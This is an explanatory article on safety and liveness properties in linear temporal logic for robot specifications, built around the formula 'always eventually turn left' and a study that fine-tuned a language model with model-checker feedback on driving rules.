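# Safety and Liveness Properties in Robot Specifications: The Case of "Always Eventually Turn Left"

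## How robot behaviour is written down as a specification

In robotics, a specification is a precise statement of what a robot must do and what it must never do. Engineers use specifications to check a robot's control program before it runs, or to have a computer construct the program. Everyday language is too imprecise for either purpose, so they use a formal language, usually linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about what happens over time. Two common kinds of requirement are safety properties, which mean that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually happens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) gives "Always eventually turn left" as a sample requirement for a driving controller. This requirement is a liveness property.

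A driver at a junction with traffic lights can understand a passenger's instruction to turn left, even though it leaves several things open. One is whether to turn at once or when the road allows it. Another is how often to turn, since a delivery van on a fixed round might turn left at the same junction every day for years. The instruction also leaves open whether the driver must wait for a green arrow or can use a gap in the oncoming traffic, and what to do if the arrow never lights up. A driver settles all this from habit and knowledge of the rules of the road, but a control program has only what somebody has put into it.

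### Propositions, traces and controllers

The smallest unit of an LTL specification is a proposition, a statement that is true or false at each time step, such as "the left-turn light is green". Yang and colleagues, who used a language model to write driving instructions and checked the results automatically, describe road situations with ten propositions: three about traffic lights, three about other cars, three about pedestrians and one about a stop sign. These allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations at each step, though many never occur on a real road. The car can stop, turn left, turn right or go straight. These actions can appear in formulas just as propositions can, so "turn left" is true at exactly the steps when the car turns left.

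The controller is the rule that chooses the robot's next action based on what the robot has observed so far. Everything the controller does not choose (lights, other cars, pedestrians, a stalled engine) belongs to the environment. Together, the controller and the environment produce a trace, which is an infinite sequence of time steps. Each step consists of the propositions that are true at that time and the action the controller chooses. Here are six steps of one trace, with only two propositions to keep it readable.

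| Step | Left-turn light green? | Oncoming car? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | stop |
| 2 | no | no | stop |
| 3 | yes | yes | stop |
| 4 | yes | no | turn left |
| 5 | no | no | go straight |
| 6 | no | yes | stop |

The controller determines only the last column. At step 3 the light is green but another car is coming, so the controller waits. At step 4 the road is clear and the car turns. To complete the trace, suppose that the new road leads round the block back to the junction and that the same six steps repeat forever. The infinite trace is an idealisation, since no real car drives forever. It suits programs such as operating systems, for which halting is abnormal, as Pnueli (1977) pointed out in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*.

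### The operators of linear temporal logic

An LTL formula combines propositions using the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and operators that refer to later steps. In the table, p and q stand for any propositions or formulas.

| Formula | Reading | It holds at a given step if |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next p | p holds at the following step |
| F p | eventually p | p holds at this step or at some later one |
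| G p | always p | p holds at this step and at every later one |
| p U q | p until q | q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that |
| p W q | p weak until q | p U q holds, or else p holds for ever |

X and U are the basic operators, and the others follow from U. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, give the definitions in full. Write σ for a trace, and σ, i ⊨ φ for "the formula φ holds on σ at step i". Then:

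σ, i ⊨ p U q exactly if there is a step k ≥ i such that σ, k ⊨ q, and σ, j ⊨ p for every j with i ≤ j < k.

F q is shorthand for True U q. A condition that is always true drops out, and what remains is that q holds at some step k ≥ i. G p is shorthand for ¬F¬p: at no step from now on does p fail. Weak until needs no new machinery either, since p W q is just (p U q) ∨ G p. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. (Many papers write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G. The meaning is the same.)

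On the six-step trace, the formula X turn left holds at step 3, because the robot turns left at step 4, and fails at step 1. The formula G(turn left → green left-turn light) holds on the whole trace because the only left turn in each round comes when the left-turn light is green. At every other step, the "if" part is false, so the "if … then" statement counts as true.

The English word "until" can mean either U or W, which differ when the awaited event never happens. Suppose a car is told "do not turn left until the light is green", but the light is broken and stays red, and the car waits in front of it for ever. The car violates (¬turn left) U green left-turn light, because U requires the light to turn green at some step. It would satisfy the same formula with W, which has no such requirement. Choosing U therefore makes the car's compliance depend on whether the traffic light works, which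 is probably not what the engineer intended.

Three formulas about left turns show how much a specification's meaning depends on the choice and order of its operators. The first column of the next table lists only actions, because the formulas mention nothing else.

| Trace | G ¬turn left | F turn left | GF turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop at every step | holds | fails | fails |
| stop, turn left, then stop for ever | fails | holds | fails |
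| stop, turn left, stop, turn left, and so on | fails | holds | holds |

G ¬turn left ("never turn left") is the negation of F turn left ("turn left at some point"), so exactly one of them holds on any trace. GF turn left ("always eventually turn left") requires F turn left to hold at every step, meaning that a left turn is either happening or still to come. On the trace with a single left turn, F turn left holds at steps 1 and 2. It fails at step 3 because no left turn remains, which makes GF turn left false. On the alternating trace, the next left turn is never more than a step away, so GF turn left is true.

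So GF turn left means that the car turns left again and again, without end. The formula sets no rate, so a car that turns left at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with ever longer gaps, satisfies it as fully as one that turns left at every other step. The order of the two letters matters. FG turn left means that from some step onwards the car turns left at every step, which the alternating car fails to do. Beginners tend to mix up GF and FG, and the lecture slides in Brown University's *Linear Temporal Logic* compare them side by side.

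### From single traces to controllers

Each verdict so far has been about a single trace. A controller can produce many traces, because the lights and traffic vary from run to run. The controller satisfies a formula only if every trace it can produce satisfies it.

A controller can fail to satisfy both a formula and its negation, even though one of the two must hold on any single trace. For example, suppose a controller turns left when the left-turn light is green and no car is coming, and otherwise stops. In some environments it turns, so it does not satisfy G ¬turn left. In an environment where the light stays red it never turns, so it does not satisfy F turn left either. It does satisfy G(turn left → green left-turn light), because it never turns on red, whatever the lights and traffic do.

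The possible traces depend on a model of the environment, which someone also has to write. For a traffic light that cycles through three colours, Yang and colleagues use three states, one per colour, and exclude combinations such as green and yellow together. An engineer who does not trust such a model can allow transitions from every state to every other. This misses no possible behaviour, but checking the specification then takes far more computation.

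*Synthesis for Robots*, a survey of the field by Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018), distinguishes the question of whether a given system satisfies a formula from the question of whether one can generate a system that is guaranteed to satisfy it.

Model checking applies to an existing system. A program automatically checks whether every trace of a given controller in a given model satisfies the formula. In the driving study, the program is NuSMV, an open-source model checker. The method first combines the controller and model into one diagram. Each state in the diagram pairs a state of the environment with a state of the controller, so the paths through it are exactly the runs the two can produce together. There may be infinitely many endless paths, but the diagram has finitely many states, so every endless path has to go round in loops. Pnueli already described a procedure that uses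 this fact to check formulas of the form "whenever p happens, q eventually follows". For GF turn left, the procedure is to remove every state where the car turns left and search what remains for loops. If the car can reach such a loop, it could circle there for ever without another left turn, and the formula fails. Otherwise, the formula holds.

When a check fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, a trace that breaks the formula. Yang and colleagues give one for the requirement that a car must not turn right while another car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right. The controller looked left, then checked for pedestrians, then turned. NuSMV found a run in which a car appears from the left just after the controller has moved on to the pedestrians. The controller does not look left again, and its car turns into the other car's path. The researchers argue that a human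 reader would hardly have spotted this, and they have a point, because each instruction is reasonable and the fault lies in the time that passes between them.

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from the formula that satisfies the specification in every permitted environment. Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2009) describe the construction as a game between robot and environment. At each step, the environment first changes the sensor readings, and then the robot responds. If the robot has a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the environment does, the algorithm outputs that strategy as a controller. Otherwise, it reports that the specification is unrealizable.

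Their running example is a robot that searches a workspace of twelve regions for somebody named Nemo. It has to look in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8, stay put with its camera on while it sees him, and resume the search if he disappears. The search requirement for region 1 is GF(region 1 ∨ Nemo seen), and the other three regions have formulas of the same shape. GF, or "always eventually", is the natural way to specify a patrol, because the robot has to keep coming back to the same places.

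A second example, in which a robot herds animals, has an unrealizable specification. One rule required the robot to start herding a dog on sight unless it was already herding a cat. An early version of a second rule required it to start herding a cat unless it was already herding a mouse, and a third rule forbade herding a dog and a cat together. The robot could not obey all three rules if it saw a dog and a cat at once, so the algorithm produced no controller, and the researchers corrected the second rule.

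Synthesis from a general LTL formula can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. Kress-Gazit and colleagues therefore use a restricted form called GR(1), roughly "if the assumptions about the environment hold, then the robot's guarantees hold". Synthesis time for GR(1) grows only with the cube of the number of states.

With either method, the guarantee applies only to the model. The driving study's check assumes that every action succeeds, so a command to turn left always results in a left turn, and the 2009 synthesis method assumes perfect sensors. Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman acknowledge in their survey that a robot with a provably correct controller can still fail where the model differs from reality. A better model would help with such failures, but not with a formula that fails to capture what its author wanted, because the formula is the only standard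 of correctness in either method.

### Where the ideas come from

The terms "safety" and "liveness" were used in the study of computer programs before they were used in robotics. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wanted to prove properties of programs in which several processes run at once, whose events can occur in too many orders to test exhaustively. He distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. The two need quite different proof techniques. For an ordinary program with correct input, "it never stops with a wrong answer" is a safety property and "it stops" is a liveness property. Lamport recalled in a later note on the paper that he took both words from Petri nets, a way of modelling concurrent systems, though he cautioned in a footnote to the paper that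 their meanings there are not equivalent to his.

In the same year, Pnueli proposed temporal logic as a tool for reasoning about programs, with F and G as its two operators. He counted the present as part of the future, so F p holds if p is true now. He was mainly concerned with G(p → F q), which expresses promises such as "the operating system eventually grants every request". All his examples are programs, but he remarked in passing that the framework also covers "Robot driving programs".

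Roboticists were slow to adopt temporal logic. According to the 2009 paper, researchers used a related logic for a walking robot's controller in 1995. A decade later, *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots* (Fainekos, Kress-Gazit and Pappas, 2005) used model-checking tools to find a plan that satisfies a temporal logic formula, then translated the plan into continuous motion. In this early work, the robot did the same thing whatever happened around it. *Where's Waldo?* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) added sensor inputs to the formula, so that the robot's behaviour could depend on what it found on the way.

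## How safety and liveness properties differ

Lamport's two phrases, that something will not happen and that something must happen, are enough to classify the clear cases, but they help less with a requirement such as "turn left within 30 steps". A left turn must happen, which sounds like liveness, yet a car that has waited 30 steps has failed permanently, just like a car that has turned on red. Classifying such requirements takes exact definitions. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls that he defined safety rigorously in 1984, and that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness in 1985.

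### The two definitions

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as the set of traces that have it. Every LTL formula defines such a set.

A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The violation happens by some identifiable step, and nothing the robot or the traffic does later can undo it. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however badly the run has gone so far, has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

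To put this in symbols, let Σ be the set of all possible steps, each with its true propositions and its action. Σ\* is the set of finite sequences of steps and Σ^ω the set of infinite ones. Write σ[..i] for the first i steps of the trace σ, and αβ for the finite beginning α followed by the continuation β. Then:

P is a safety property exactly if, for every σ ∈ Σ^ω with σ ∉ P, there is an i ≥ 0 such that σ[..i]β ∉ P for every β ∈ Σ^ω.

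P is a liveness property exactly if, for every α ∈ Σ\*, there is a β ∈ Σ^ω such that αβ ∈ P.

The case i = 0 matters only for a property that no trace satisfies, which is already irreparably violated before the first step. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, writes the second definition as Prefixes(P) = Σ\*, meaning that every finite sequence is the beginning of some satisfying trace. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, explain that an observer who sees only a finite part of a trace can always detect a violation of a safety property but never one of a liveness property.

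The continuation β can be any sequence, even one that the robot's controller cannot produce or the traffic does not allow. The classification depends only on the formula, so F turn left is a liveness property even for a car whose steering has jammed to the right. A controller can exploit the difference between what could still happen and what it will actually do.

### The left-turn formulas under these definitions

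"Never turn left on red" can be written as G(turn left → green left-turn light), if every light other than green counts as red. If a trace violates this formula, then at some step k the car turns left while the left-turn light is not green. Every continuation of the trace's steps up to and including k also violates the formula, because it still contains step k. The formula is therefore a safety property.

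A liveness proof runs the other way. It starts from an arbitrary finite beginning α and has to supply a continuation that works.

If the car turns left at the first step after α, the trace contains a left turn, so F turn left holds whatever the car does afterward.

The trace satisfies GF turn left if the car turns left at every step after α, because at any step of the whole trace, a left turn is then either happening or still to come. A single further turn would not be enough.

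A car that stops at every step after α satisfies FG ¬turn left, "eventually never turn left again", however many times it turned left during α.

The proof does not require these continuations to be sensible. It can use one in which the car turns left at every step, even though the car would then drive in circles, possibly through oncoming traffic.

GF turn left and FG ¬turn left are negations of each other, so exactly one of them holds on any trace. Since both are liveness properties, no finite run can decide between them. The negation of a liveness property is therefore not always a safety property, although it is for F turn left, whose negation is the safety property G ¬turn left. No trace can satisfy both GF turn left and FG ¬turn left, so the conjunction of two liveness properties is not always a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider mention that Gordon Plotkin, whose mathematical picture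 of the two classes they use, disliked their definition of liveness for this reason.

They defend it by arguing that no definition could be more permissive. Suppose someone calls a property a liveness property even though some finite beginning α has no continuation that satisfies it. Then α is itself a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property is at least partly a safety property.

Alpern and Schneider examine two stricter definitions of liveness. The first, "absolute liveness", requires that adding any finite beginning to a trace that satisfies the property produces another trace that satisfies it. GF turn left meets this requirement, but the response property G(green left-turn light → F turn left), "whenever the light is green, the car eventually turns left", does not. A trace on which the light is never green and the car never turns satisfies the response property, but the trace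 violates it if we add a first step where the light is green and the car stops. Excluding response properties would be odd, because "every request is eventually served" is a standard example of liveness.

The second, "uniform liveness", requires a single continuation that works after every beginning. It would exclude a rule such as "if the light is green at step 1, eventually turn left at every step; otherwise eventually never turn left again". Every beginning has a continuation that satisfies this rule, but no single continuation works for all of them. Alpern and Schneider concede that they cannot prove their definition correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined. Later literature has largely kept their definition.

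### What a deadline changes

"Turn left within 30 steps" has a long but simple formula:

turn left ∨ X turn left ∨ XX turn left ∨ … ∨ X²⁹ turn left,

where X²⁹ stands for 29 X's in a row. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking*, define bounded eventualities in this way. If a trace violates the formula, the car has not turned left at any of steps 1 to 30. Cut the trace off after step 30. No continuation can put a left turn back into those 30 steps, so the formula is a safety property. It is not a liveness property, because a beginning of 30 stops has no satisfying continuation.

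The same happens to "always eventually". With G in front, the formula above forbids any stretch of 30 steps without a left turn. The car that turns left at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies GF turn left, but after step 32 its next turn comes only at step 64. By the end of step 62 it has gone 30 steps without turning left, and no later turn can undo the violation. A longer deadline only postpones the failure, since the gaps between turns grow without limit.

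A requirement to turn left within a deadline is a safety property, even if the deadline is a million steps. Without a deadline, it is a liveness property. The difference is easy to miss because "eventually" usually implies some unspoken limit in ordinary speech. *From Liveness to Promptness* describes the same habit among designers, who tend to read the operator F ("eventually") as a bounded wait of unspecified length. The paper introduces a "prompt-eventually" operator, which requires that a bound exist but does not require anyone to specify it.

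Counting in steps keeps the proof simple, because every infinite trace has a thirtieth step. If the deadline is in seconds, a trace can contain infinitely many steps that together take only 20 seconds, with each step shorter than the last. The car might never turn left on such a trace, yet the 30-second deadline never arrives. The violation is sure to appear only if we assume that time advances without bound. Henzinger (1992) makes this point about real-time systems in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, arguing that the implicit "liveliness" of time moves properties towards safety, so that a bounded response has many characteristics of safety.

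The two formal definitions of safety also differ slightly in how they treat properties that count steps. Lamport's 1984 definition assumes that repeating a state a finite number of times never affects whether a property holds. A deadline in steps violates that assumption, since a car that stops at step 1 and turns at step 2 would miss the deadline if the first step were repeated 30 times. Alpern and Schneider's definition does not make this assumption.

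### Splitting a property into two parts

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Stop until you turn left" combines a safety requirement, that the car not go straight or turn right before its first left turn, with a liveness requirement, that a left turn eventually happen. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

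The proof constructs the two parts. Let P be any property. For the safety part, take the set P̄ of all traces whose every finite beginning can still continue into a trace in P. All of P lies inside P̄. If a trace lies outside P̄, it has a beginning with no continuation in P, and every other trace with that beginning lies outside P̄ as well. So P̄ is a safety property. (It is in fact the smallest one that contains P.)

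For the liveness part, let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside P̄. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. Otherwise, every continuation of α lies outside P̄ and is therefore in L.

L consists of the traces in P and the traces outside P̄, so any trace in both P̄ and L must be in P. Conversely, every trace in P is in both P̄ and L. Hence P = P̄ ∩ L.

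Alpern and Schneider make the argument using topology, treating two traces as close if they agree for a long time from the start. Safety properties are then the closed sets, meaning each contains every trace that its members come arbitrarily close to. Liveness properties are the dense sets, meaning each has members arbitrarily close to every trace.

The formula for "stop until you turn left" is stop U turn left. Its safety part is stop W turn left ("stop unless you have turned left"), and F turn left can serve as its liveness part.

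| Trace | stop W turn left | F turn left | stop U turn left |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop, stop, turn left, then go straight for ever | holds | holds | holds |
| stop for ever | holds | fails | fails |
| go straight, turn left, then stop for ever | fails | holds | fails |
| go straight for ever | fails | fails | fails |

The split into a safety property and a liveness property is not unique. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) construct one using Büchi automata, which are finite-state machines that read an infinite trace and accept it if they visit marked states infinitely often. The automaton for stop U turn left needs only two states. It starts in "waiting", stays there as long as the car stops, and moves to "done" when the car turns left. "Done" is marked, and the machine never leaves it. If the car goes straight or turns right while the machine is waiting, the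 machine has no move and rejects the trace.

Marking "waiting" as well gives the safety part. The machine then also accepts a car that stops for ever, so the safety part is stop W turn left. Leaving "waiting" unmarked and adding a marked state as the target of every move the original machine lacked gives the liveness part. This machine accepts any trace on which the car does something other than stop, so the liveness part is F ¬stop. This is weaker than F turn left, but it is enough, because the safety part allows the car only to stop before its first left turn, so the first thing it does other than stop must be a left turn.

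One further theorem in the 1985 paper should make a reader cautious about what a split proves. If there are at least two possible steps, every property is also the conjunction of two liveness properties. Even "never turn left on red" can take this form:

- never turn left on red, or else stop for ever from some step on;
- never turn left on red, or else turn left for ever from some step on.

Any finite beginning can continue in a way that satisfies the "or else" part, so each line is a liveness property. No trace can satisfy both "or else" parts, so the two lines together mean exactly "never turn left on red". A conjunction of liveness properties may therefore hide an ordinary prohibition. P̄ makes the prohibition explicit, because it contains every requirement of P that a finite run can violate.

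### "Always eventually" and "eventually always"

GF and FG both describe what happens in the long run, and both give liveness properties when applied to something the car can do at every step. Alur and Tinelli call GF "repeatedly" and FG "persistently" in their course notes *Liveness Requirements*. FG p implies GF p, because if p holds at every step from step k onwards, then at any step p holds either then or later. GF p implies F p. Neither implication works in reverse.

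The choice between GF and FG matters, for example, when a robot has to find out where it is. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) describes a robot that moves imprecisely and has a sensor for landmarks in known places. The robot is "localized" when it knows its own position. The paper considers what counts as success by comparing two trajectories. Both satisfy GF localized, because the robot is localized again and again on each. Only Trajectory A also satisfies FG localized, because on it the robot eventually knows its position for the rest of the run.

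In the other kind of run, a robot might pass a landmark, drive out of range, lose track of its position and then meet the next landmark. This may be fine for a robot that needs a position fix now and then, but it would be little use to one that has to know its position at every moment of a delicate job.

GF is normally the right choice for events such as turns and visits. Sakçak and colleagues use it, in effect, for a robot that must keep revisiting a goal region, meaning that the region appears infinitely many times in the trace. FG would require the robot to reach the region and never leave. GF is too weak for conditions that should last, such as being parked or localized, because it lets the condition lapse infinitely often.

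### Counterexamples and proofs

Safety and liveness properties fail in different ways, so a model checker has to report their failures differently. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes a counterexample to a safety property as a finite trace whose last state contradicts the property. For "never turn left on red", this is a run that ends with the car turning left on red. A counterexample to a liveness property is, in its simplest form, a path into a loop that does not contain the desired state.

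Take the controller that turns left when the left-turn light is green and no car is coming, and otherwise stops. Put it in a model where lights and traffic can change freely. Against GF turn left, a model checker can return this run:

| Step | Left-turn light green? | Oncoming car? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | turn left |
| 2 | no | no | stop |
| 3 | yes | yes | stop |
| 4, 5, 6, … | as steps 2 and 3, repeating for ever | | stop |

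The turn at step 1 does not save the controller, because GF turn left requires another turn after it. The same run would not count against F turn left, for which the car must have turned neither before the loop nor inside it. Against FG ¬turn left, the loop would have to contain a left turn. (Whether real traffic could behave like this is a question about the assumptions an engineer makes.)

Looking for such loops is enough because the model has finitely many states. Biere, Artho and Schuppan use the term "lasso" for a path that leads into a loop.

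When the combined model of car and environment has finitely many states, F turn left can imply a deadline. Suppose the model has 50 states. A run that goes 50 steps without a left turn must revisit a state, and repeating that loop gives a run that never turns left. So F turn left holds for this controller exactly if the car always turns left within 50 steps. This equivalence can fail once the engineer adds a fairness assumption, for instance that the light turns green again and again. The car then eventually turns left on every permitted run, but the light can stay red for any finite number of steps first, so no deadline is guaranteed.

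Biere, Artho and Schuppan use loops to turn a liveness check into a safety check. They extend the model with a copy of one earlier state and a flag that records whether the desired event has happened. The model checker considers every possible choice of state to copy. It then checks that whenever the current state equals the saved one, the flag is already set. If this safety property fails, the run has returned to an earlier state without the event happening, and the model can repeat that loop forever. The original property is still a liveness property. Somebody watching a real car does not know whether it can repeat its behavior in this way, so an hour without a left turn does not show that the car violates F turn left.

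Proofs of safety and liveness properties also take different forms. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Lamport's 1977 paper illustrates this with two processes that share a buffer that can hold at most b messages. One process adds messages and the other removes them, and the proof shows that the number in the buffer always stays between 0 and b.

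To prove a liveness property, one looks instead for a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever. For example, if a traffic light counts down from 20 to green and the road is clear, the count falls by one at each step, so a waiting car eventually gets its turn. The proof fails if something can reset the count.

Lamport's buffer also shows that liveness proofs need stronger assumptions about the environment than safety proofs do. His model at first allows runs in which only one of the two processes ever acts. He notes that these runs do not violate safety, but that a proof of liveness must exclude them. A process that never runs cannot overfill the buffer, but it can leave a message waiting forever. Similarly, a traffic light stuck on red does not make a careful driving controller unsafe, but it can keep the car waiting forever.

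### Two common errors

In Lamport's more recent wording, safety concerns what a program is allowed to do, and liveness what it must eventually do. This wording is less likely to mislead, since people often take "safety" to mean physical safety. Alpern and Schneider list "first come, first served" as a safety property because nothing can undo serving someone out of turn. For a car, "never turn left before turning right" is also a safety property, even if it only reflects the driver's preference. "Turn left within 30 steps" is another, and in heavy traffic a car might be able to satisfy it only by turning into an oncoming lorry.

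Conversely, "whenever somebody presses the emergency button, the car eventually stops" is a liveness property, even though lives may depend on it. A car that drives on for an hour before stopping still satisfies the formula. To protect people, the requirement needs a deadline, which also makes it a safety property in the technical sense.

A requirement can be neither a safety property nor a liveness property. "Turn left exactly once" is not a liveness property, because no continuation can satisfy it after a second left turn. It is not a safety property either, because a car that never turns left violates it, even though at every step the car could still go on to satisfy it. A specification that combines "never turn left on red" with "always eventually turn left" is also neither. The only property that is both is the trivial one that every trace satisfies. If a trace violated a property that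 was both, safety would require that trace to have a beginning with no satisfying continuation, but liveness guarantees that every beginning has one.

An engineer also cannot always separate the safety and liveness parts of a specification by sorting its lines into "never" and "eventually". Suppose one line reads "after a right turn, never turn left" and another reads "eventually turn left". A car that turns right at step 1 has not yet broken either line on its own, because it has made no forbidden left turn and a later left turn would satisfy the second line. But no continuation satisfies both lines, so the specification as a whole has already failed at step 1, and checking the "never" line alone would not detect this.

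## The left-turn specification and the study it comes from

The formula GF turn left comes from the supplement to *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, which Yang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin released as a preprint in 2023 and presented at the MLSys conference in 2024. They wanted a language model to write better driving instructions. The usual way to adapt a model to such a task is to have people compare pairs of its answers, which is slow and expensive. Yang and colleagues used a model checker instead of human judges, and preferred whichever answer satisfied more traffic rules.

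### From written steps to a score

The researchers asked Llama2-7B, a small language model from 2023, for the steps of tasks such as "turn left at traffic light". Before any further training, it gave four steps: approach the light, wait for the left-turn light to turn green, wait for oncoming traffic to clear, then turn left and proceed through the intersection.

A model checker cannot process such a list, so the method first translates it. A second query prompts the language model to rephrase the steps using only the study's propositions and actions, so that "oncoming traffic" and "opposite car" do not count as different things. The rephrasing can also introduce mistakes, which training is meant to make rarer too. A parser then splits the sentences into verb phrases and keywords such as "if", and an earlier algorithm called GLM2FSA turns the phrases into a finite-state controller with one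 internal state for each step of the instructions.

NuSMV checks this controller, combined with a hand-written model of the junction, against 15 rules. The answer's score is the number of rules the controller satisfies. The check assumes every commanded action succeeds.

For each task, the researchers sampled several answers and compared them in pairs. Five answers give up to ten pairs. They used about 3,000 pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. They repeated the training with five random seeds and found little variation, but the seeds changed only the order of the data, so this is only weak evidence of how the method would perform with other data or another starting model.

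The score gives every rule the same weight, so a controller that breaks one rule loses one point, whether it turns into oncoming traffic or never moves.

### The fifteen rules

Yang and colleagues print the rules as LTL formulas. Here they are in plain words, classified by the definitions of Alpern and Schneider.

| Rule | In plain words | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whenever there is a pedestrian, the car eventually stops. | liveness |
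| 2 | Never turn left while a car is oncoming and the left-turn light is not green. | safety |
| 3 | Never go straight unless the traffic light is green. | safety |
| 4 | Whenever there is a stop sign, the car eventually stops. | liveness |
| 5 | Never turn right while a car is coming from the left or a pedestrian is on the right. | safety |
| 6 | At every step, stop, go straight, turn left or turn right. | safety |
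| 7 | If the traffic light or the left-turn light is ever green, then at some step the car does something other than stop. | liveness |
| 8 | Whenever the traffic light is not green, the car eventually stops. | liveness |
| 9 | Never turn left or right while a car is coming from the left. | safety |
| 10 | Whenever the traffic light is green, the car eventually does something other than stop. | liveness |
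| 11 | Never turn right without a green traffic light while a car is coming from the left. | safety |
| 12 | Never turn left without a green left-turn light while a car is oncoming or coming from the left or right. | safety |
| 13 | Whenever there is a stop sign and no car is coming from the left or right, the car eventually does something other than stop. | liveness |
| 14 | Never go straight while a pedestrian is in front. | safety |
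| 15 | Never turn right at a stop sign while a car is coming from the left. | safety |

The nine safety rules all describe something that must hold at every single step, so one bad step settles the matter. For the six liveness rules, one continuation works after any beginning: the car alternates for ever between stopping and going straight. Every demand to stop eventually and every demand to do something else eventually is then met, whatever the lights show. (Going straight on red would break rule 3, but the classification looks at each rule by itself.)

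The study's controllers can output an empty symbol, meaning no action, and a step with no action breaks Rule 6. In the supplement's NuSMV code, however, the action always has one of the four permitted values, so no controller can break the rule there.

Several rules overlap. Any controller that satisfies rule 5 also satisfies rules 11 and 15, because rule 5 forbids every right turn in front of a car from the left. Rule 12 also implies rule 2. Deleting rules 2, 11 and 15 would not change which controllers satisfy every rule, but it would change the scores of the others. Under the full set of rules, a controller can lose four points (rules 5, 9, 11 and 15) for a single right turn in front of a car from the left if there is also a stop sign and no green light.

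The rules also have gaps. No rule forbids turning left on red when the road is empty. Only rule 1 protects pedestrians on the left from a left turn, and a car can satisfy it by stopping long after it has passed them. No rule requires the car to turn left, even when that is the task. Rules 7, 10 and 13 come closest, but any movement satisfies them, which matters for the scores given to controllers that defeat the purpose of the trip.

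### What the training achieved

The share of rules satisfied rose from 60% before training to above 90% after it, or from about nine of the 15 rules to about 14. Yang and colleagues measured this share every 20 epochs (passes through the training data) up to 200, and it rose both on tasks from the training data and on tasks held back from it. This shows that the model applied what it had learned to new driving tasks. Because the rules stayed the same throughout, the result does not show whether the model would do better on a rule it was never trained on. The researchers expected some overfitting to driving and accepted this because they wanted a specialist model.

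They also ran controllers in Carla, an open driving simulator. Each run produced a finite sequence of propositions and actions, and the researchers calculated the percentage of runs that satisfied each of the first five rules. All five percentages were higher after training. But Rules 1 and 4 contain "eventually", and without some further convention, a run that stops after a few minutes is not enough to determine whether such a rule is satisfied.

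The only evidence for real roads concerns perception. Grounded SAM, an object-detection model, recognised cars, pedestrians and traffic lights about as accurately in real photographs as in Carla images at equal confidence. Yang and colleagues concluded that the controllers would transfer directly to real driving systems. That conclusion seems too strong, because similar perception accuracy does not ensure that brakes and steering will behave as they do in the simulator, and the check relied on the assumption that such problems would not arise.

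### The two printed controllers

After training, the model's answer for the left turn had three steps: approach the light and observe the left-turn light, stop if it is not green, and turn left if it is green. The answer no longer included the instruction to wait for oncoming traffic. Yang and colleagues report that the controller built from the old answer fails rule 12, while the one built from the new answer satisfies all 15 rules.

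The supplement includes a NuSMV module for each controller. Both modules first declare nine true-or-false variables for the lights, cars, pedestrians and stop sign. They then declare a variable called action, which starts as stop and can be stop, turn left, turn right or go straight. A list of cases follows, and NuSMV applies the first one whose condition is true.

| Module | Condition at this step | Action at the next step |
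|---|---|---|
| Before training | left-turn light not green | stop |
| | left-turn light green, no oncoming car, no car from left or right, no pedestrian on either side | turn left |
| | any of those cars or pedestrians present | stop |
| | the car is turning left | go straight |
| | anything else | stop |
| After training | left-turn light not green | stop |
| | left-turn light green | turn left |

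The last two cases of the first module never apply, because the first three cover every possibility: the light is not green, it is green and the way is clear, or it is green and something is in the way. So the car never goes straight, and the "proceed through the intersection" step in the original answer has no effect. The module is also stricter than the answer it represents, which required the driver to wait only for oncoming traffic.

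The words "next step" appear in the third column of the table because the code sets next(action), the action's value one step later. Suppose the left-turn light is green at step 7 and red at step 8, and the way is clear at step 7. Both modules then make the car turn left at step 8, on red. The study's mathematical definition of how a controller and a model combine instead puts the light and the controller's response to it in the same step.

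Neither reading of the modules reproduces the reported result for rule 12. If the modules respond in the same step, both turn left only on green and satisfy the rule. If they respond one step later and the lights and traffic can change freely, both can turn left on red in front of a car, which violates the rule.

The diagrams of the two controllers in the supplement fit the result better. In the first diagram, the controller checks for a green light, checks for an oncoming car in a later step, and turns left in a step after that. By then the light can be red again and a car can be coming, so the turn breaks rule 12. It also breaks rule 2 if the car is oncoming, although the paper mentions only rule 12. NuSMV found the same fault in the right-turn controller. In the second diagram, the controller sees the green light and turns left in a single transition, so no time passes between the two.

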